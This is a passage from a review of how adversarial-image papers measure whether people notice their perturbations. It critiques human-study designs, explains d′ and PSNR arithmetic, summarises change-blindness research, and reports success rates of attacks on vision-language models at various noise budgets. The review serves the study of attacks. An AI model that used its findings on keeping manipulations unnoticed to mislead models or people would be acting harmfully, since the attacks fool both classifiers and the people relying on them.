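Claims about semantic attacks spread in a similar way. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes ColorFool and Natural Color Fool in its survey of related work as using colour changes "to improve naturalness", but cites no test on people to support this. A reader could easily take the claim for an established finding.

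### Ten recent papers

The table below covers ten attack papers from 2025 and 2026. Most came from four searches of a preprint server, two of which used terms for human studies, and the other papers came from the literature discussed above. This selection makes papers with human tests more common in the table than in the field.

Six of the ten papers are new here. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, generate images for the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) attacks shopping recommendations by altering product photographs. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, change an image's latent code but penalise pixel changes above 16/255. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) is about altering portraits to disrupt face-swapping software, and *Let the Carrier Carry the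 Attack* (2026) is about generating adversarial images for classifiers. The sixth is DiffAttack, whose entry relies on Fazlija's review. A dash marks a missing entry and does not mean that the paper omits the detail.

| Paper | Participants | Task | Original shown for comparison? | Clean images included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | no human study | | | |
| DiffAttack | no human study | | | |
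| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | 26 | Pick the altered face or answer "the same" | yes | yes, within each pair |
| *AUV-Fusion* | 100 | Tell altered from original product images, 5 seconds per pair | yes | yes, within each pair |
| *IAP* | 28 | Choose left, right, both clean or both adversarial | — | yes |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, first study | 10 groups | Label single images "perturbed" or "clean" | no | yes, 25 of 50 |
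| Same paper, second study | 10 | Select the 20 most perturbed of 40 images | no | no |
| Shaar and colleagues | 8 | Label single images original or modified | no | yes, 50 |
| *STYLEAT* | 181 | Judge whether two pictures show the same person | — | yes, unedited pairs |
| *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* | — | Rate artefacts from 1 to 5 after 2 seconds | no | yes, 25 of 100 |
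| *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* | — | Judge generated images | — | — |

The tasks measure different properties, so nobody can rank these attacks by comparing their scores. In the face-swapping study, the task does not fit its stated purpose, which was to find out whether the difference in lighting between the altered portrait and the original is acceptable. Participants saw one picture at a time and rated its artefacts, so their answers do not measure how different each portrait looked from the original.

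Sample sizes also vary widely. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), a paper on defences, surveyed 330 people recruited online, a larger group than any in the table. Each person judged whether 50 images had been perturbed. The aim was to find out what different perturbation budgets mean for human viewers.

### How the design changes the conclusion

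Responses to clean images can reverse a study's conclusion. In the first study of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, viewers had a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 2% at a budget of 16/255. Together these rates give a d′ of about 1.9, which corresponds to about 90% correct answers in a forced choice between an altered and a clean picture. The viewers could therefore tell the two kinds apart well, but they were cautious about calling an image altered, which is why the hit rate alone seemed to show that most altered images pass a human check. At 8/255, the false-alarm rate was 6.9% and d′ was about 0.9, or roughly 73% correct. The d′ and percent-correct values are approximate because they come from rates averaged over groups.

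In the second study, each of the ten participants saw ten images from each of four attacks. They were told that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed and had to select 20, but all 40 were perturbed. The average selection rate across the attacks therefore had to be 50%, however visible the changes were. Participants selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from the paper's own M-Attack-V2. This ranks the four attacks by how visible their changes are relative to each other, but 32% is not a detection rate, because participants would have had to leave out half of the images even if all the changes had been obvious.

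The ranking also shows that norms and human judgement can give opposite results. The same paper's "Imperceptibility" column contains only norms. At 16/255, SSA-CWA has slightly larger norms than AnyAttack, which would suggest that its changes are easier to see, but participants found AnyAttack's changes easier to see by a wide margin.

In the *h-space* study, volunteers picked the altered face 35% of the time. The study describes this as statistically identical to chance because there were three possible answers, but one third is the expected score only for someone who chooses among the three at random. If every pair contained one altered face, a volunteer who saw the alteration in 35% of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest would also score 35%. The result could therefore mean that volunteers saw no alterations and guessed, or that they saw the alteration in about a third of the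 pairs.

### Claims of invisibility without viewers

Du and colleagues write that their CAPTCHA images are "indistinguishable to both humans and DNNs" (deep neural networks). They measured how often the images fooled classifiers, how many steps each attack took, and the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches a text description. None of these measures what people can distinguish. A picture of a goldfish in a bowl, for example, can match its description perfectly and still look artificial. Du and colleagues also did not test whether people can solve the puzzles, as a CAPTCHA requires.

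In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (2025), Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues make a more careful argument without testing whether viewers notice the changes. They train a model to resist attacks using brain scans from a person who looked only at unaltered photographs. Their method therefore assumes that adversarial versions would have produced nearly the same brain activity, which they support by arguing that the changes are invisible.

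Nakajima and colleagues conclude that the changes in their adversarial images are imperceptible to the human eye, based on two full-reference metrics, which compare an image with its original. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the typical size of the pixel changes in decibels (dB), and higher values mean smaller changes. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. They rely on a rule from an earlier study, apparently one on image compression, that people cannot perceive a change if PSNR exceeds 40 dB and SSIM exceeds 0.985. Their images, made with a budget of 2/255, had an average PSNR between 43.3 and 44.6 dB, with SSIM between 0.985 and 0.989.

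The PSNR condition adds nothing to the budget. The formula is

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMSE),

where RMSE is the square root of the average squared change, in levels from 0 to 255. If no value changes by more than 2 levels, RMSE cannot exceed 2, and PSNR must be at least 20 × log₁₀(127.5), or about 42.1 dB. Every image within this budget therefore passes the 40 dB test, whatever pattern the changes form. The SSIM condition could have failed, and one of the four attacks only just reaches the threshold after rounding. An average near the threshold also suggests that some individual images fall below it.

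Changes of 2 levels may well be invisible to most people, but the evidence is the earlier study's threshold, and its viewers presumably judged compression errors. Applying that threshold to adversarial noise assumes that people are no better at seeing it than compression errors with the same PSNR and SSIM.

### What a human study has to report

Fazlija and colleagues propose a reporting standard for studies of realness. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a reader needs at least the following from any human study of adversarial images:

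- the exact question, the answer options and the score expected from guessing
- whether the original was available, how long each image stayed on screen and how large it was
- the number of altered images, the strength of the changes, the attack's success rate, and whether the researchers showed every attempt or only the images that fooled the model
- the number of clean images, and any control with ordinary noise
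- what participants knew beforehand, including the share of altered images and any examples or practice
- how many people took part, who they were, what they earned and how long they spent
- how many people the researchers excluded, and by what rules
- results for clean and altered images separately, with their spread
- the planned sample size, the statistical test and any margin of equivalence

A control with random noise matters if the claim is about the adversarial pattern in particular. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a forced-choice recognition test that mixes adversarial images with clean images and images with random noise. Each participant sees a given picture with only one type and level of noise, so nobody can recognise it from an easier noisy version.

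Exclusions can remove a large part of the sample. Sen and colleagues kept 42 of 68 participants after excluding those who failed simple attention checks. In Fazlija's first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited provided usable ratings. Seventeen failed a colour-blindness test, although the recruitment platform had already screened out people who reported being colour-blind. Another sixteen failed a comprehension check, which required picking out the modified image in at least five of six pairs.

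This check removes people who misunderstood the task, but it also removes some who are poor at spotting edits. Those who remain have also just read an explanation of common image modifications, so they may notice more than someone scrolling past a picture.

The statistical test matters because authors usually want to show that people see no difference. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, since a small study may find no significant difference only because its estimates are imprecise. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true difference is larger than a margin fixed in advance, and the data must rule this out in both directions. With the usual 5% threshold, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

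Suppose that real photographs score 0.1 points higher than altered ones on Fazlija's scale from −2 to +2, where the equivalence margin is 0.2. In a small study with a standard error of 0.15, the confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.35. The difference is not significant, but the study does not establish equivalence either, because the true difference could well exceed 0.2. In a larger study with a standard error of 0.04, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. The difference is significant, but the images still count as equivalent because the whole interval lies within the margin.

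The calculation must also allow for repeated ratings, because 50 ratings from one person are not independent. Fazlija and colleagues do this with a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of the attack from differences between participants and between images.

They recommend about 50 participants because, when they repeatedly drew subsets of people from their first three experiments, groups of 50 gave stable averages. The margin of 0.2 comes from the same simulations and reflects how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied, so it measures the noise in the ratings, not how fake an image must look before anyone would act on it. The figure of 50 applies only to this kind of rating study. A forced-choice experiment with fewer people can be precise if each person completes many trials, although it may then provide little information about how much viewers differ.

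## How people notice changes in ordinary photographs

Psychologists studied how people overlook changes in photographs long before researchers proposed semantic attacks. They used ordinary edits, such as moving a railing or removing a chimney. Because these edits were not selected to fool a classifier, the results can provide a simpler test of the argument that people miss edits that fit the scene.

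### Changes during a brief interruption

People are often slow to notice a large change in a scene if something interrupts their view as it happens, an effect called change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, produced it by alternating two versions of a photograph. Each version appeared twice in a row, for 240 milliseconds each time, and an 80-millisecond grey blank followed every appearance. Viewers pressed a key when they saw the change and then had to describe it, so guessing didn't help.

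In each of 48 photographs, one object or area changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. A separate group of five people had briefly described each scene beforehand. The researchers classed an object as being of central interest if at least three of the five mentioned it, and of marginal interest if nobody did. Ten viewers needed an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find the central changes and 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find the marginal ones, even though the marginal changes covered more of the picture. A few changes took more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds.

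Viewers found both kinds of change much faster when a word on the screen named the changing part in advance, so poor visibility does not explain the delay. Rensink and colleagues conclude that people see a change only while they are attending to the thing that changes. A sudden change normally causes a flicker in one place, which attracts attention, but the blanks make the whole picture flicker, which hides the local flicker. Without the blanks, viewers needed only 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds) and no longer found central changes faster.

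These results support part of the attackers' reasoning, because an attacker who recolours a wall but not the person in front of it is editing the kind of area that viewers tend to check last. However, a plausible change can still be easy to notice if it affects something interesting. A helicopter that moves a few degrees across the sky is as plausible as a railing that moves behind some people, yet viewers found the helicopter four times faster.

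Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, used only plausible changes, so that viewers could not easily tell from one picture whether it had been edited. Even so, nine viewers found 97% of the objects that appeared or disappeared and 92% of the colour changes when the second version instantly replaced the first and the edit caused a sudden local flicker. When a quarter-second blank separated the versions, a different group found only 57.4% of the object changes. Another group watched the object fade in or out over 12 seconds without interruption and found 64.3%, not significantly different from the result with the blank.

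All nine viewers missed one colour change even when the swap was instant. It covered 1.7% of the picture and altered the colour strongly, but it changed the contrast with the surroundings by only 2%. Simons and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes miss colour changes that leave the contrast almost unaltered. This would help attacks such as ColorFool and cAdv, which keep the lightness of the original, go unnoticed. But the evidence comes from a single picture, and at most one viewer missed the change in 43 of the 64 colour pairs.

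### Objects that belong in the scene

A more direct test of plausibility compares changes to objects that belong in a scene with changes to objects that are out of place. Hollingworth and Henderson (2000), in *Semantic Informativeness Mediates the Detection of Changes in Natural Scenes*, found that viewers were better at detecting changes to out-of-place objects. This advantage remained when viewers had nothing to gain from deliberately memorising odd objects, and differences in where they looked did not fully explain it. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* describes an explanation in which out-of-place objects give viewers more information. A bird flying underwater tells viewers something they could not have inferred from the rest of the picture, whereas a fish adds little because they already expect one.

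Other results show a weaker effect of an object's consistency with its scene. *Similar mechanisms of temporary bindings for identity and location of objects* used photographs of rooms containing an object that either did or did not belong there. On a scale from 1 to 6, raters put the likelihood of finding the object in the room at 5.8 for objects that belonged and 1.9 for the others. Accuracy at detecting changes was 79.6% for scenes with an out-of-place object and 76.6% for scenes without one, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that any effect of consistency in that experiment was small, though it does not show that consistency has no effect.

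Visual salience, the degree to which something stands out from its surroundings, can also matter more than meaning. *The Elephant in the Room* found that meaning had more influence than salience on the order in which people looked at the objects in a scene, but that salience had more influence when they had to detect changes. An edit that makes sense can therefore still attract attention because it is bright or colourful.

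These experiments also differ from a colour attack in what they vary. Hollingworth and Henderson compared objects that belong in a scene with objects that don't, but a wall belongs in a room whether it is cream, green or striped. An exact test of the attackers' argument would give the same object either a plausible or an implausible new appearance, with changes of the same size.

### Comparing two versions side by side

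In a side-by-side comparison, both versions stay in view, so the viewer can check the same part of each repeatedly. An edit that takes ten seconds to find when the versions are shown one after the other, with a blank screen between them, may then be obvious. But the comparison still takes effort, because no flicker marks the edit and the viewer usually has to look back and forth between the pictures.

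People can miss differences between images even when they don't need to move their eyes to compare them. In *Comparison blindness*, Scott-Brown, Baker and Orbach (2000) showed viewers two simple patterns close enough together to see both at once. Viewers found it as hard to compare the contrast of these patterns as to compare patterns shown one after the other. A cue to the location of the difference made it easy to see. The patterns had only a few elements, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would overlook an edit to a photograph, but it does show that putting the original next to the edited version doesn't guarantee detection.

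Meaning can also influence this kind of search. In *The Effects of Scene Inversion on Change Blindness* (2000), viewers compared photographs shown simultaneously, half of them upside down. Turning a scene upside down makes it harder to understand but leaves its colours and edges intact. Viewers detected changes of central interest more easily than other changes in upright scenes, but not in inverted ones. When the two versions flickered instead, inversion did not affect this advantage. The paper interprets this as evidence that visual features, rather than meaning, usually lead people to the change during flicker. Rensink and colleagues instead attribute the faster detection of central changes to high-level interest.

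A result from one of these tasks therefore cannot be used to estimate the result of another. Viewers given five seconds per pair, as in *AUV-Fusion*, may miss changes that they would find with more time, particularly edits in the background. But viewers who press a key to switch between versions in the same place, without a blank, see the local flicker that made most changes obvious within a second. Sen and colleagues' arrow-key method would produce this flicker if the screen updated without a gap.

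### Spotting an edit without the original

Most people who encounter an edited photograph never see the original, so the plausibility of the edit is more likely to matter. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) asked 707 people online to judge ten photographs each, five of them edited. Participants had no time limit and never saw the same scene twice. Some edits were physically plausible, such as removing wrinkles or adding a boat to a river. Others were impossible, such as shearing the top of a bridge so that its angle did not match the rest, or making a shadow fall the wrong way. A fifth type combined all four edits in one picture.

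Participants correctly identified 72% of the original photographs and 60% of the edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. Those who called a photograph edited then chose the altered part on a grid of nine regions. They located 45% of the edits, compared with 24% expected by chance. In a second experiment with 659 people, the researchers took their own photographs to be sure that nobody had altered them before. They also asked participants to choose a region even when they thought the photograph was original. In 10% of the trials with edited photographs, participants called the picture original but picked the right region, so they had picked up some information about the edit without changing their answer.

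People detected the impossible edits more often than the plausible ones in the first experiment but less often in the second. The amount of physical change predicted detection better than plausibility did. Nightingale and colleagues measured this change as the average colour difference between corresponding pixels of the original and edited photographs. Across the 30 edited pictures in the second experiment, the correlation between this measure and the detection rate was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. In the first experiment it was only 0.34, possibly because JPEG compression had added noise to the measurements.

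This is strong evidence against a simple rule that people miss sensible edits and notice senseless ones. People may have missed some impossible edits partly because they did not recognise them as impossible. Nightingale and colleagues cite research showing that people accept a shadow as long as it is roughly right. An edit's plausibility therefore depends on what viewers expect, which may differ from what is physically possible. The correlation with pixel change may not apply to attacks that shift every colour at once, because the researchers consider their measure more useful for local edits than for changes to the whole image, such as a filter.

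*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) comes closer to an exact test by varying the plausibility and size of the edits separately. A generative model replaced part of a photograph with something that either fitted the scene or did not. In one picture, the smaller edits turned a dog into a cat or a toaster (9.7% of the image), and the larger edits turned a bed into a leather ottoman or a surfboard (33.8%). Fifty-nine people viewed 60 scenes, some of them untouched, and judged whether AI had modified each one while a webcam recorded where they looked.

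Participants answered correctly for about half of the edited pictures. In Deng's statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times higher for implausible edits than for plausible ones. A general tendency to answer "modified" cannot explain this difference, because the same people judged both kinds. Plausibility had no significant effect on how much participants looked at the edited area, but when they did look at it, they missed plausible edits more often. They were more willing to accept an object like the cat as part of the original than an object like the toaster.

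This study supports the attackers' argument better than the others do, but it has weaknesses. Deng calls the sample pilot-scale. GPT-4o, an AI model, checked the pictures for visible flaws and may have missed some that made the implausible objects look worse to people. The analysis also assumes that plausibility affects every participant equally, which tends to make the results look more certain than they are.

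People can notice an edit from its pixels even when its content makes sense. Editing models often compress and rebuild the whole picture, which slightly alters areas outside the intended edit. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, removed these side effects by restoring the original pixels everywhere except in the edited region. They then tested 153 people on real photographs and on edited images with and without the restored background. Restoring the background reduced the share of edited images that people detected from 63.8% to 56.2%.

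The table compares these results with those of Nightingale's group. The d′ values for Nebioglu and colleagues are approximate because they come from the average rates.

| Images | Unaltered images judged correctly | Edited images judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | 72% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Same study, second experiment | 58% | 65% | 0.56 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, ordinary AI edits | 71.6% | 63.8% | 0.92 |
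| Same study, original background restored | 71.6% | 56.2% | 0.73 |

These sensitivities correspond to choosing correctly 65% to 74% of the time in a forced choice between an edited and an unedited picture. People miss many edits, and they also judge 28% to 42% of the untouched photographs to be edited. The drop in the last row means that viewers can sometimes catch a semantic edit through changes unrelated to its meaning, which is important for attacks that work through a generative model. Nebioglu and colleagues used older generative models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, so newer ones may leave fainter traces.

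### When pixel noise is visible

The attackers also argue that people notice noise more readily than a plausible edit. None of these experiments compared the two, but basic facts about vision help predict when noise will be visible. Contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern relative to their average brightness. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast a person can see, so when sensitivity is high, people can see fainter patterns.

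Sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine the pattern is, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle. One cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe, and a thumb's width at arm's length covers about two degrees. People are usually most sensitive at a few cycles per degree, where they can see contrast well below 1%. Sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns, and at around 50 cycles per degree even strong stripes blend into uniform grey.

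Suppose an attacker adds stripes one pixel wide to a grey wall in a photograph, alternately raising and lowering the pixel values by 4 levels. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, the stripes have 30 cycles per degree and are hard to see. If someone enlarges the picture to four times its width and height, the same stripes have 7.5 cycles per degree and may become obvious, although the perturbation budget is still 4/255.

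The background also affects whether people notice a change. Gravel hides noise through contrast masking, in which a pattern is harder to see on top of another with similar spacing and orientation. Nightingale and colleagues cite earlier findings that people have more trouble detecting contrast changes in complex real scenes than in simple patterns.

Noticing a recoloured wall usually doesn't depend on these limits, because the colour difference is large and covers a wide area. Viewers who miss the change either didn't pay attention to the wall or accepted its colour as normal. The experiments make both explanations plausible, especially when viewers see only the edited picture and have no particular interest in the wall. They don't show that such an edit is less noticeable than noise, which may be too faint to see at all.

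## Human detection of pixel noise

Whether people notice pixel noise depends on how much of the image it affects as well as how strong it is. In an experiment with three photographs, many participants failed to see a change of 128 levels out of 255 when it affected only one colour value. When noise covered the whole of one of the photographs, half of the same participants noticed it by about 4 levels.

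### Why no norm fits human judgement

Sharif and colleagues tested the L0, L2 and L∞ norms by asking people to label altered thumbnails. Sen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people may put two altered versions of a thumbnail in different classes even when both are equally far from the original by one of these norms.

The study by Sharif's group leaves open whether norms can predict when people first notice a change. The group tested only three norms and had to fix the distances in advance. It also used handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Sen and colleagues point out that people notice small changes in normal-sized pictures well before they would label the pictures differently.

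Sen and colleagues designed their arrow-key experiment to avoid these limits. They altered each of three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, in ten ways. Each photograph was 299 by 299 pixels. Two of the alterations were adversarial noise computed to fool the image classifier Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates in a single step whether raising or lowering each colour value does more to mislead the classifier, then shifts each value in that direction by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds up its noise over many smaller steps. The other eight were simple patterns, ranging from a single red value to the whole picture. All the values in a pattern moved towards the middle of the brightness range by the same number of levels, up to 128.

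The participants were online workers, who earned $5 and took 33 minutes on average. They didn't know which alteration to expect, and they could give up if they still saw nothing at the strongest setting of a pattern. In four extra trials, the picture stayed the same until step 20, when it suddenly became very noisy. The analysis includes only people who stopped within two steps of step 20 in all four trials, which excludes anyone who reported a change well before it happened.

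The simple patterns make it possible to test all the norms at once. If a pattern changes s colour values by a levels each, its Lp norm is

a × s^(1/p).

Two patterns that change the same number of values therefore have the same norm at the same strength, whatever p is. None of these norms matches human judgement, because people noticed such patterns at different strengths. On the cat, 288 scattered red values had to change by a median of 62 levels before people noticed, but 288 red values around the eyes had to change by only 37. On the panda, 288 scattered values had to change by 57.5 levels when all of them were red, but by only 31 when they were the three colours of 96 pixels.

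The table shows how large five changes to the panda were when the median participant noticed them. The L2 and L3 columns (p = 2 and p = 3) follow from the formula. The FGSM row is approximate because it is based on the assumption that every value changed by the same amount.

| Change to the panda | Values changed | L∞, in levels | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 980 | 380 |
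| All three colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 530 | 200 |
| Square in the centre | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 190 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 610 |
| FGSM noise | 268,203 | about 4 | 2,060 | 260 |

If one of these norms matched human judgement, all the numbers in its column would be the same. Instead, the largest value is 14 times the smallest for L∞, more than nine times for L2, and about three times for L3. Sen and colleagues also found that L3 came closest across their data, but they caution against using any pixel norm to define a small change. Three other measures also failed: SSIM, a comparison of how often each intensity occurs in the two pictures, and the distance between the pictures' neural network features.

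People noticed the change to the square earlier than the change to the whole picture, which the norms do not predict either. For the same change in levels, every norm is at least as large for the whole picture as for the square, so people should have noticed the whole-picture change at least as early. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda, whereas a change to the whole picture creates no new edge.

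The two adversarial alterations roughly show how strong noise must be before people see it. FGSM noise on the panda became noticeable at about 4 levels per colour value. PGD noise on the macaw became noticeable at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, a root-mean-square change of 2 levels, though some values changed by more. Both figures are well below the budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 that many attacks use.

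Someone who comes across a single altered picture would probably need stronger noise to notice it than Sen's participants did, because they knew that each picture would change and could return to the original at any time. Flicker may also have helped them as one version replaced another.

A norm could also fail because people disagree about which pictures look alike. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, tested this because their attack depends on a person's choices. A program produces altered pictures that fool the classifier, a person picks the ones most similar to the original, and the program uses those choices to generate new ones. Twenty students and researchers saw up to 20 altered versions of a traffic sign or a tiny photograph and picked the five closest to the original. Salamati and colleagues report that the choices were consistent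 across participants and could differ from a ranking by the L1 norm, the sum of all the changes. This suggests that people share a sense of similarity that norms don't fully capture, although the participants had similar backgrounds.

### Concentrated and evenly spread noise

Noise that is smaller on average can be easier to see if it is concentrated in a few places. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked programs that detect faked faces. For each picture, they computed individual noise that changed some pixel values much more than others, depending on how strongly each value affected the program's output. They also made universal noise, a single pattern that fools the program on most pictures. They limited each change in both kinds of noise to 2.5, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255.

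In one study, 775 people compared clean pictures with noisy versions on a web page. They gave 39,680 scores from 1 to 5, with 5 for the least degradation. Each of the four conditions contained 300 pairs, and one condition paired each clean image with itself.

| Second picture in the pair | Average score | RMSE of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The same clean picture | 4.49 | 0 |
| Random noise | 4.39 | 2.17 |
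| Universal noise | 4.21 | 2.05 to 2.16 |
| Individual noise | 3.45 | 1.27 to 1.50 |

Identical pictures scored 4.49 out of 5, so some people reported degradation where there was none, and the other scores are best compared with 4.49. Universal noise lowered the score by 0.28 points from that baseline. Individual noise lowered it by more than a point, even though it was about a third smaller by RMSE. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score for individual noise to distortions that are "local but condensed", and recommend that future attacks keep the noise smooth.

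The paper describes the universal noise as visually negligible. The 0.28 difference in scores is small, but with thousands of scores in each condition, it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Universal noise also scored lower than random noise of nearly the same size, perhaps because it contains repeated local textures that people can recognise as a pattern. Most people seem to have found the universal noise hard to see, but it was probably not invisible to everyone.

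Spreading noise evenly is not ideal either, because some parts of a picture hide it better than others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, used a model from image compression to estimate how much each pixel can change before people notice. The limit for a pixel is

T + B − 0.3 × min(T, B),

where T is the amount that the surrounding texture can hide and B the amount that the local brightness can hide. The last term corrects for the overlap between the two effects. On a plain background T is zero and only brightness matters. B is about 17 levels in black areas, only a few levels near mid-grey, and 6 levels in white areas.

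Wang and colleagues applied this model to FGSM and to MIM and DIM, two attacks that build up noise over ten steps. In the original attacks, every colour value could change by up to 14 levels. In one alternative, the limit varied with the texture and brightness of each area. In another, they divided the picture into small blocks, separated each block into coarse and fine wave patterns, and put most of the noise into the patterns that people see least well. They set the noise strength so that all three versions of each attack fooled other classifiers about equally often.

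Ten volunteers saw each altered picture beside its original for two seconds, then rated it from 1 ("visually bad and very disturbing") to 5 (excellent, with almost imperceptible distortion). Each volunteer rated 50 pictures per version.

| Attack | Average success rates | Same limit everywhere | Fitted to texture and brightness | Fitted to visible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28–30% | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
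| MIM | 39–40% | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| DIM | 50–51% | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

Noise with the same limit across the whole image scored close to 2, meaning poor quality with disturbing artefacts. Moving the noise greatly improved the scores without making the attacks less successful. This is good evidence that how easily people see noise depends on where it is in the image, as research on contrast masking would predict.

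However, none of the versions made the changes invisible. Pictures from the best method averaged below 4, the score for slight distortion, although Wang and colleagues describe them as "almost imperceptible", which is a score of 5 on their scale. The texture-based version had to go beyond twice the model's limits to succeed as often as the original attacks, so many of those changes should have been visible according to the model.

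### Judging a picture without its original

Someone who sees only the altered picture has to decide whether its grain is added noise or part of the photograph. In the first human study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, viewers caught 42% of the altered pictures at a perturbation budget of 16/255 (d′ of about 1.9) and 27.4% at 8/255 (d′ of about 0.9).

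When these viewers called a picture altered, they were usually right. Altered and unaltered pictures were equally common, and about 95% of the pictures they flagged at 16/255 were altered (42 hits for every 2 false alarms), compared with about 80% at 8/255.

The detection rates would have been much higher if the same viewers had been less cautious. Suppose that they had been as willing to call a clean picture altered as to call an altered picture clean. In the standard model of signal detection, the hit rate is then

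Φ(d′/2),

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Viewers would have caught about 82% of the altered pictures at 16/255, while wrongly flagging 18% of the clean ones. At 8/255 they would have caught 67% and wrongly flagged 33%. An instruction or a reward that changed people's caution could therefore more than double the detection rate at 8/255 without any change in how well they see.

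The d′ estimate for 16/255 is imprecise because false alarms were rare. A 2% rate on 25 clean pictures is one false alarm for every two viewers. d′ would be about 2.1 if the true rate were 1% and about 1.5 if it were 4%. In either case, viewers could still tell noisy pictures from clean ones well.

Viewers also mistook clean pictures for altered ones more often in the test at 8/255, even though the noise budget does not affect clean pictures. They may have been less sure what an altered picture looked like when the noise was fainter, and started to suspect natural grain or blur.

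The second study ranked four attacks by how visible their changes were. All four had the same budget of 16/255, but participants found AnyAttack's changes the easiest to see, followed by SSA-CWA's, and selected M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 far less often. One reason is that the attacks used different amounts of their budget. If the paper's L1 figures are averages per colour value, as their size suggests, SSA-CWA changed each value by about 15 levels on average, AnyAttack by about 14, M-Attack-V2 by about 10 and M-Attack by only 8.

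The authors conclude that M-Attack-V2 is no easier to see than M-Attack despite its slightly larger norms. The two attacks' selection rates, 30% and 32%, differ by far less than the variation in the results, about 8 to 10 points. But ten participants are too few to show that the attacks are equally visible, particularly when selecting a picture from one attack leaves fewer selections for the others.

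### Calling noise imperceptible

Attack papers still call noise "imperceptible" at budgets where these viewers often saw it. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) use the word for attacks that make a model describe a different picture from the one it receives. They note that many such attacks use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, and they test their own at five budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. They omit the altered pictures from one figure on the grounds that at 4/255 no pixel value changes by more than 1.6% of the full range. That reasoning relies on the size of the change, but the median participant in Sen's experiment noticed FGSM noise of about that size on the panda.

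Visibility matters less to an attacker with full access to the victim model. At 4/255, the attack by Zhang's group made a model completely replace the original object with a chosen one in 38.2% of cases. An attack counted as a success only if the model identified the new object and answered that it was present and the original was absent. On video, the attack succeeded in 35.9% of cases at 1/255, which allows each pixel value to change by only one level.

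Attackers who have to compute their noise on substitute models usually need stronger noise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that M-Attack-V2 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 13% of cases at a budget of 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. The viewers' d′ roughly doubled between 8/255 and 16/255, so an attacker who doubles the budget to fool the model more often also makes the noise much easier for people to see.

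### Picture content, screens, time and expectations

Textured areas hide noise, but people also look at some parts of a picture more carefully than others. The cat's eyes are a small, detailed area, yet people noticed weaker changes there than in the same number of scattered values. Sen and colleagues expected this because viewers pay attention to eyes. An attack that hides noise in detailed areas could therefore put it where people look most carefully. Smooth areas are no safer, since Wang and colleagues observed the worst artefacts there.

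The resolution and size of the picture also affect how visible the noise is. Salamati and colleagues found that an average change of 4% made a 40-by-40-pixel picture of a traffic sign look fuzzy. Viewers can zoom in on parts of a large photograph, and Wang and colleagues advise their readers to do so to see the artefacts clearly. Someone who scrolls past the same photograph on a phone may see none of them. Sen's participants used desktop computers, laptops or tablets, but not phones. Online experiments rarely control screen brightness or viewing distance, both of which Fezza and colleagues could control in their calibrated test room.

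More time should help people find faint or local noise, particularly when they can compare two pictures. Wang's participants had two seconds per pair, while Sen's had no time limit. But these experiments also differed in their pictures, noise and questions, so their results can't show how much difference the time made. A direct test would show the same altered pictures for different lengths of time.

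People's expectations can matter as much as their ability to see the noise. In the labelling task, viewers knew they were looking for perturbations, and half of the pictures contained them. Ordinary viewers have no such warning, so even if they see the noise clearly, they may attribute it to a poor camera or heavy compression rather than suspect an attack.

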